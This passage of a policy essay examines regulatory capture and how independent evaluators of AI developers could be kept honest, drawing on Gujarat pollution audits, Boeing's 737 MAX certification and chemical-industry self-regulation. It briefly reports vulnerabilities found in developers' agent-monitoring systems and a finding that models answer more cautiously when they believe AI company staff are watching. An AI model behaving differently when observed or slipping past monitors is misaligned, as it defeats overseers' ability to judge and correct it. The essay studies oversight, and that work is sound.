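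In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in 9. Seven experts mentioned officials' deference to high-status industry figures, and seven mentioned companies' influence on the media. Most experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out competitors. But most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

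Interviews are good for finding channels that leave no public record, such as a conversation that kept an issue off an agenda, but they cannot establish how often companies use each channel or what difference it makes. Wei and colleagues also showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most, and the table may have prompted some answers. The experts disagreed about what the public interest requires. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. Without an agreed goal, it is hard to show that a policy has moved away from the public interest.

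*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) compiled 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape the public story, especially the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright.

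The count shows that journalists reported many kinds of corporate pressure, but it does not show that 249 acts of capture took place. A company that argues against a rule may be right, and it may also fail to change the rule. For example, developers opposed duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act, but the final law included them. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm without influencing any official. Articles from the weeks around a summit or negotiation are also likely to contain more lobbying than a random sample, and they leave out whatever companies kept private.

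Researchers could get closer to proof by following one requirement from its first draft to its final text. The EU's code of practice, for example, went through several public drafts. If a testing duty disappeared between two of them, a researcher could check which companies had objected, what evidence they gave and whether independent specialists agreed with it. This would connect a company's action to a change in a rule, though it would not reveal what happened in private meetings.

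### The bill that Anthropic drafted

Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The draft is unusually direct evidence of what a company did, because the company supplied the text itself. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to win in court before it could block a dangerous model, and would have overridden state laws on AI.

To call this capture, a critic must first say what the public interest requires. One reasonable account is that the government should delay a model whenever the expected harm exceeds the cost of delay. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a delay would cost $2 billion, officials should delay any model with a risk of catastrophe above 2%. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Under that standard, a judge who asked whether the model would cause a catastrophe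 would allow one with a 40% risk, while a judge who asked whether the risk exceeded 2% would stop it.

The draft's instruction to weigh the harm of an order could have led the judge to ask either question. But the judge would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators, so the people best placed to estimate the risk might have had little influence on the answer. This supports critics such as Hashim.

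A defender could reply that officials also make mistakes, and that a president could use the power to block models to punish companies he dislikes. A court hearing would protect against that. But this argument does not explain the ban on departmental standards, which a court could also have reviewed. The hearing also need not come first, since California's plan would hold it after an immediate order.

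Even a weak power to go to court would have strengthened federal oversight, because no federal law lets the department stop a model in this way. But the draft could still have moved policy towards the industry, because a company that escaped state duties to report incidents or undergo audits would have faced less oversight than before. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak from strong capture by comparing a rule with no rule at all, which would overstate the benefit of a federal bill that displaced existing state laws.

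The draft did not become law. Carpenter and Moss use "capture" only for policy that industry consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest, so one failed draft does not meet their definition. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have since moved in the opposite direction on state law.

Anthropic's intentions are harder to establish. A company that wanted weak oversight or one that feared arbitrary government could have written this draft. The revisions Anthropic promised after the leak, and Amodei's stricter outline of 30 November, may reflect a sincere response to criticism or a retreat after bad publicity. The company's next bill will be better evidence, particularly if it lets officials act before winning in court.

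The draft was therefore an attempt at influence that would have weakened oversight in some respects, but the public evidence does not establish capture. The draft also shows why so many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worry about agenda-setting. Legislators with few specialists may edit a company's text instead of writing their own, and may never think to add a power that the company left out.

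### Balanced committees, published contacts and funded opponents

The usual remedies try to keep industry's information while limiting its control. One is a balanced committee, which gives independent experts and public-interest groups seats beside companies. Thaw's case suggests such a committee can produce a workable rule, but his data do not show that balance was the cause. His condition that the government must adopt the committee's advice is risky where companies might vote as a bloc. A safer version would let officials reject the advice if they publish technical reasons. American courts already expect something similar in some cases. In 2013 a federal appeals court overturned an air-quality standard because the EPA had not adequately explained why it departed from its scientific advisers' recommendation.

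Governments can also publish records of companies' contacts with officials. Federal law requires many American advisory committees to hold open meetings and keep detailed minutes, so Thaw could read what the health committee's members said. Wagner notes that the main statute on American rulemaking does not require agencies to record the conversations they have before they publish a proposed rule. Financial regulators published logs of their meetings after the 2008 crisis, but this did not stop firms from winning concessions.

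Publishing the content of a proposal may do more than publishing a list of meetings. Anthropic promised its revisions only after the draft became public. A legislature could require companies to publish any bill text they give to lawmakers. Some companies would then make their suggestions orally, but a long bill is hard to convey that way.

A government can also fund somebody to argue against the industry. Wagner favours having watchdogs present throughout the process to keep both officials and companies alert, though she does not test the idea. Most American states fund consumer advocates who oppose electricity companies' requests to raise prices. The economists Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller found that regulators tended to allow utilities lower profits in states with such an advocate. States that create advocates may also appoint tougher regulators, so the advocates may not account for the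 whole difference.

An equivalent for AI would be cheap. A fund of $5 million a year could employ 20 specialists at $250,000 each. If a single developer with $50 billion in annual revenue paid the whole amount, it would spend 0.01% of that revenue. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and advocacy for similar reasons. The fund would need fixed terms and a board independent of both developers and the agency, since a watchdog that had to ask either of them for money each year might soften its criticism.

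Opponents would also need information. A consumer advocate can examine an electricity company's accounts, but an AI watchdog that sees only a developer's published summaries cannot check the developer's claim that a stricter test is unnecessary. Wagner describes a rule that penalizes companies for gaps in their evidence. When a power station's emissions monitor breaks down, the EPA assumes that emissions are close to the worst case until the monitor works again. A regulator could similarly assume that a safeguard had failed whenever a developer could not produce the logs, which would give the developer a reason to keep them and let the watchdog see them.

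## Do evaluators stay independent when the developer pays?

A regulator that lacks the skill to interpret a developer's logs can rely on an outside evaluator. But if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator risks losing business by reporting bad news. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If it reports a serious failing, it has a 50% chance of losing the contract, for an expected loss of $5 million. If it omits the failing, it has a 10% chance of being found out and losing $20 million in future work from all its clients, for an expected loss of $2 million. The evaluator therefore has a financial incentive to omit the failing.

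Officials could assign the work themselves, so that the developer could not punish a critical report. They could also re-check the evaluator's findings. If re-checking raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 30%, staying silent about a problem would cost the evaluator $6 million on average, and the evaluator would be better off reporting it even if the developer still chose who did the work. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat combined the two remedies.

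### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Private auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already contained safeguards. An auditor had to renew its certification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report.

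The plants still hired and paid the auditors, and the audits were poor. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300 (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

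In 2009 and 2010, alongside the experiment on extra inspections, the researchers and the regulator changed the system for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

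Towards the end, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. The auditors appear to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

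The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly about the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had evidence that those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

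The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When the regulator found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest audits gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up because the regulator was already willing to act against them. If it had never closed plants, honest audits might have changed nothing.

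### Which part of the reform worked

Each plant in the reformed group got all of the reforms, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on some of them. When the accuracy bonus began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else may have changed that year.

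Tentative evidence also suggests that re-checks work by themselves. Audit firms that were recently re-checked at a plant under the old system became more accurate at such plants. Higher pay alone probably did little, since firms working in both groups had the extra income and still reported less honestly for the clients that hired them directly.

Only a logical argument supports random assignment and the central fund. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if their fee were fixed. An assigned auditor whose work nobody re-checked could keep the fee without measuring anything, or take a bribe. Officials who assigned AI evaluators but never checked their work could not expect Gujarat's results.

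The researchers estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Boeing employees who approved Boeing's designs

Regulators can also delegate checks to the firm's own staff. The FAA has long done this because it has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft. Under an arrangement that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed employees who could approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

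The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating most of the detailed approval work to Boeing employees. The delegated work included the safety assessment of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development and allowed it to act on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

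In an investigation published in September 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure, long enough for the result to be catastrophic. At least four delegated employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

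Boeing also withheld information from FAA staff making a decision that the agency had not delegated. The FAA group that set pilot training requirements believed that MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed conditions, although Boeing had extended it to low speeds. As a result, airlines' manuals did not tell pilots about MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022. Ending delegation would have removed a conflict of interest but would not by itself have given the FAA the information Boeing withheld.

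Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for delegated work and give that person an FAA adviser to talk to directly. Managers who interfere can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of certain new safety-critical features.

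In February 2024, an expert panel that the law created found that Boeing had reorganised the work in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect delegated employees' pay and furlough ranking.

A developer's employee who evaluates its technology for the regulator may know about a bad simulator test that an outside auditor would not think to request. But the developer controls her career, while an auditor can lose one client and keep her job. The employee therefore needs protection from her managers and a clear duty to tell the regulator what she knows. An auditor mainly needs protection from losing the contract and a right to see the evidence.

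Embedded AI evaluators combine features of both. METR's evaluators at Anthropic work inside the company, but METR employs them, and they have no authority to approve a model for the government. Their independence may still weaken as they get to know Anthropic's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who join staff for drinks on Fridays find it harder to criticise them. Yet he thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Evaluators who kept their distance from staff to protect their independence would learn much less.

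### Who funds the evaluators and who lets them in

METR, the best-known AI evaluator, gets much of its money from donors. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. RAND (2024), a research organisation, announced that the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative, had committed about $38 million to a joint project by RAND and METR. METR has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits.

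These are large sums for a nonprofit, but a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $71 million in about half a day. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said that it also struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

AVERI, a smaller institute that campaigns for independent audits, had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies.

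METR runs on donations, so it doesn't depend on a developer's fee, but it still needs the developer's permission to access its models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to "let us back in". An organisation whose purpose is to study unreleased models could be hurt more by losing access than by losing a client.

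METR has published criticism of Anthropic and kept its access. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had found several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Anthropic gave METR much wider access that October. However, METR is prominent enough that excluding it would embarrass a developer. A developer could exclude a new evaluator with less embarrassment, and outsiders cannot see which criticisms that evaluator left out of its reports.

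Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The report, carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, also described an existing type of contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and one proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work.

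Anthropic replied that the Reuters account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. METR and Apollo later obtained better terms than those Reuters described, though Anthropic and OpenAI can still request redactions.

A company can influence a report without vetoing it. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters investigation. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed. But a legislator who reads only the first page may act on a report's emphasis as much as on its conclusions.

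Letting an evaluator see passages withheld from the public is a partial safeguard. For a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, METR (2025) received both the full and redacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. For a later review, it saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to indicate where its conclusions draw on non-public evidence. This helps readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust, since they cannot check that evidence themselves.

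### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

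Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

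In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. The three warned that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

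OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three safety researchers it fired had broken policies more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which the company denied ever dismissing staff for raising concerns. The company added that it normally keeps employment matters private and did not want a public exchange. METR declined to comment.

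Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished criticism or enforced a reasonable rule. Both may be partly true, and the company may have had different reasons for firing each of the three researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that most outsiders who commented believed the employees, though few of these outsiders could have known the facts.

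Later events give only indirect evidence of why the three lost their jobs. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. On 22 October METR published an account of weaknesses that its researcher and one from Redwood had found in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI still signed its new agreement with METR in November, although the agreement covers less than METR had proposed.

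OpenAI's dismissals could affect evaluations even if they were justified. An employee who does not know exactly what she may tell an evaluator has a reason to say as little as possible. Apollo's list of pre-approved staff partly addresses this, but OpenAI chooses who is on it. A written list of permitted topics would protect more people, especially if the employer had to give specific written reasons before punishing someone for speaking to an evaluator.

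California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators. Boeing's delegated employees have stronger protection for their ordinary conversations with the FAA.

### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

The arrangements for AI evaluation meet few of the conditions in Gujarat.

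| In Gujarat | In contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI | In laws and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | Each developer chooses its evaluators | California's expert report suggests that legislators consider letting officials assign them |
| A central fund paid a flat fee | Donors support METR; Accenture and Anthropic are investing in their partnership | Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment; California's AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence |
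| Colleges re-checked 20% of readings | Another evaluator may happen to study the same question | The EU's AI Office can test models itself; California's plan would give officials evaluators' unredacted findings |
| More accurate auditors earned more | Evaluators mainly gain or lose reputation | California's plan would let the state revoke a poor verifier's licence |
| The regulator received the reports and could close plants | The developer decides how to respond | California's plan would allow immediate orders to halt a model; Anthropic's October draft would have required a court order |

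Anthropic's draft would have required evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and tell it within 72 hours about any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But the department could have sought to block a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If an evaluator found that a company had quietly disabled a monitor, that might not have been urgent enough to report.

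The White House accord has fewer protections. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it requires outside assessments without defining who is qualified to make them or what counts as independent. Her company sells such assessments and would benefit from formal qualifications, but she is right that the accord lacks these definitions. A signatory could therefore hire a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped design.

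Some of Gujarat's reforms would need to change for frontier AI, which has few companies. The state had dozens of audit firms, and each visited a plant for about three days a year. An AI evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, and only one or two organisations may have the right skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have to learn about a complicated client. Officials could assign an evaluator to a developer for two or three years and prevent the developer from ending the contract early.

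The rate of re-checks would also have to rise. If each plant has a one-in-five chance of a re-check, an auditor with ten plants has an 89% chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that writes two reports a year would have only a 36% chance. With so few reports, a government could re-check part of every one.

Deciding what the re-check should measure would be harder. In Gujarat, the law limited soot and dust to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and re-checkers used the same equipment and procedures. A large difference between their readings suggested that the auditor had been careless or dishonest. AI safety has no agreed unit of danger and, as Krywko reports, no standard for a rigorous audit, so two careful teams can reach different findings.

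A model may also react to who is evaluating it. In August 2026 Transluce, one of the organisations now assessing OpenAI's models, reported that models behaved differently depending on who they thought they were talking to. The average effect was small, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought they were talking to AI company employees. Two honest evaluators could therefore get different results from the same model, which is much less likely when two engineers measure emissions from the same chimney.

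A bonus for evaluators whose findings match a re-check could do harm. Suppose an evaluator invents an unusual test and discovers that a model hides its mistakes, while the re-checker runs a standard test and finds nothing. The bonus formula would score the evaluator as inaccurate, although its report was more useful. Evaluators would learn to run only the standard test.

Gujarat's methods suit AI audits better when the question has a factual answer. An evaluator might report that a monitor covered every agent in June, that staff ran a test 100 times, or that the company fixed a known fault before release. A second team could check each claim against a random sample of logs, and officials could reward evaluators for accuracy without discouraging original research. For harder questions, such as whether a model would secretly work against its developer, officials would learn more by letting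 several evaluators publish their disagreements than by paying them a bonus for agreeing.

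## Does cooperation need the threat of force behind it?

Honest audits led Gujarat's dirtiest factories to pollute less, probably because the regulator was already willing to close them. The evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such regulator behind them. That may not matter if the companies share the public's aims or value their good name with officials, but it matters a great deal if they cooperate only when it is easy. Officials usually can't tell a firm's motive, so they need an approach that works in either case.

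### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes that officials start with persuasion, move to a harsher measure each time a firm refuses, and step back down when it complies. The measures form a pyramid because officials should use the gentle ones at the bottom most often and the severe ones at the top hardly ever. The book's example pyramid suits a factory or a nursing home, but a regulator could adapt it to a flaw in an AI model's safeguards.

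| Step | For a factory or nursing home | For a flaw in a model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion | Officials ask the developer to fix the flaw and agree on a date |
| 2 | Warning letter | A written finding with a deadline |
| 3 | Civil fine | A daily fine once the deadline passes |
| 4 | Criminal prosecution | Prosecution of managers who hid the flaw |
| 5 | Temporary shutdown | Suspension of the model until the developer fixes it |
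| 6 | Permanent loss of licence | Loss of permission to train frontier models |

Persuasion comes first partly because it takes fewer resources than prosecution. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes every breach spends more time in court than in mines. Punishment can also destroy goodwill, because treating cooperative managers as cheats gives them a reason to cheat. The criminologist Braithwaite watched inspectors at work in nursing homes and found that profit-making homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Managers explained that the law required the improvements or that the residents needed them.

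Some firms take advantage of an official who only persuades. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as they expected the 5% to be caught. These figures are his impression rather than a measurement, but if they are roughly right, punishing the few firms that evade a rule might keep many others obeying it.

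A regulator needs intermediate steps because a single drastic penalty is hard to use. If officials can only take a television station off the air, they will not do so over a minor breach, and the station knows it. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a severe penalty works best when officials can escalate to it gradually, since the firm can then see what will happen if it keeps refusing to comply. In a survey of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and a colleague found a group that almost never used their enormous powers, including a central bank that could take over other banks. This fits the theory, but the survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved their aims.

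The pyramid has weaknesses that matter for AI. It lets a cheat break the rules once before officials respond, which is tolerable in a badly run nursing home kitchen but not when the breach could start an epidemic. For the gravest risks, officials would have to start near the top of the pyramid. They must also be able to tell when a developer is refusing to cooperate, but a developer that says it has fixed a flaw may have fixed only the version that officials tested.

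### What next year's goodwill is worth

The political scientist John Scholz gave the pyramid its mathematical basis. In his model, a firm repeatedly chooses whether to comply or evade, and its regulator chooses whether to cooperate or punish. Each can gain briefly by exploiting the other, but both do better over time if they cooperate. Scholz recommended that the regulator play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it when it does, and forgiving it when it complies again.

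The strategy works only if the firm cares enough about the future. Suppose good relations with officials are worth 10 a year to a firm, starting next year, and the firm values each year at 0.9 times the year before. This multiplier is the discount factor, *d*. The relations are then worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90, or 10 × *d*/(1 − *d*), so the firm won't commit a breach that gains it 50 but ends them for good. If *d* is 0.5, the same relations are worth only 10, and the firm commits the breach. The gain from the breach equals the value of the relations when *d* is about 0.83.

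Forgiveness weakens the threat. If officials restore good relations after three years, even the patient firm loses only about 24, so a breach worth 50 is worthwhile again. Officials could stay hostile for longer, but Ayres and Braithwaite warn that punishing a firm that now obeys makes the government look vindictive and discourages others from complying voluntarily. A fine or an order deters the breach without a long quarrel.

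A race between developers can push *d* down. A company that expects the winner of the next two years to dominate the market places little value on goodwill in the fifth year. The discount must also reflect the chance that the relationship ends. If a developer sees a 40% chance each year that it will fall behind and close, its *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.54, and good relations are worth about 12. The race may also raise the gain from a breach, because a shortcut that saves a month is worth more to a company that is a month behind.

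Deterring an impatient firm takes a stronger threat. If good relations are worth 10 to the firm and a breach gains it 50, the expected penalty has to exceed 40. If officials can prove one breach in five, an immediate fine has to exceed 200. If the fine arrives two years later, a firm with a *d* of 0.5 counts it at a quarter of its value, so the fine has to exceed 800. In a fast-moving industry, a moderate penalty this month may therefore deter more than a much larger one at the end of a long court case.

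### A chemical industry promise without penalties

American chemical companies provided a long test of cooperation without force. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed it favourably. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required each company to keep reducing its waste, for example, but not by any particular amount. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled none for falling short.

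*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic release reports that factories must send to the EPA. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others in the same branch of the industry, adjusting for size.

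Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weak, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

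Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and concluded that membership did reduce accidents. To separate the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made firms more likely to join but should not have directly affected their accidents.

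The same two economists got the opposite result for pollution. Across 3,278 plants in the same years, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of progress. The estimate depends on the assumption that a firm's earlier membership of the association, among other things, affected its pollution only through the programme.

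One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. The company therefore has its own reasons to use good advice about explosions. If that is right, AI developers will need less compulsion to stop thieves from stealing their models than to protect strangers from what those models do.

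The programme may also have protected its members' reputations better than it protected the environment. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the industry set up its self-regulatory body, an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others. Outsiders may have learned to tell careful firms from careless ones, or membership may have made careless firms look careful, the danger King and Lenox had described.

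### What certification added

From 2005 members had to obtain certification from independent third parties, which addressed the obvious weakness of letting companies grade themselves. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach on 1,136 facilities and also found no significant average effect on accidents.

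Certification could have had a modest effect that these results missed, because plants' emissions swing widely from year to year. Still, the results should worry anyone who hopes that outside checks will be enough by themselves. If a code sets no limit on pollution, a certifier can confirm that a company has a plan to reduce waste without checking whether the plan is ambitious. And although a certifier's bad report gives an association better grounds to expel a member, it doesn't make expulsion a serious penalty.

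The industry's own figures are more favorable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, and members' record in the 1990s looked worse when compared with that of non-members.

King and Lenox note that INPO, the nuclear operators' association, twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in protecting it.

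A wider survey supports the same conclusion. In *Cooperative Implementation of Federal Regulations* (1996), the legal scholar Douglas Michael reviewed American programmes that left firms to work out their own compliance in fields such as food safety, workplace safety and pollution. He found that the successful ones gave firms choices they were competent to make, rewarded them for the extra effort, and kept close monitoring and some direct enforcement in reserve. He judged success from case studies, so his conclusion is less firm than it would be if he had measured the programmes' effects.

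Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which firms keep such promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were the least likely to follow through. This supports the pyramid's order of events. Officials should be visibly able to catch cheats, but threatening a firm at the outset may produce a promise it never meant to keep.

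### Voluntary promises about AI

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release and protecting model weights. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues used public disclosures to score all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

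The scores measure what companies disclose, which is not quite the same as what they do. A company may guard its model weights well without saying how, and some secrecy about security is sensible. But if outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping a promise, officials have no grounds to escalate, so even a willing regulator could not have used that promise as the bottom step of an enforcement pyramid.

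Later promises fared similarly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025, and several had published nothing by then. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its word, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Neither episode led to a penalty. California and New York have since made publishing a safety framework a legal duty.

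Anthropic's pledge to pause was more specific than most. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic announced the change before it had to act on the old version, so it did not break a promise in the ordinary sense. The repeated game predicts this kind of change from a company in a race. A developer that pauses alone loses its position, and its pause may not make the world safer if a less careful rival takes the lead. Unlike one developer's voluntary pledge, a binding rule that stopped every developer at the same point would remove that objection. California's law would not have held Anthropic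 to the old version either. It requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but they may rewrite them if they publish the new version and explain why.

Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators without being ordered to. But both did so after embarrassing incidents and while legislators were drafting laws, so it is hard to tell how much they acted out of goodwill and how much out of fear of what Congress might do.

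### Eighteen days in June

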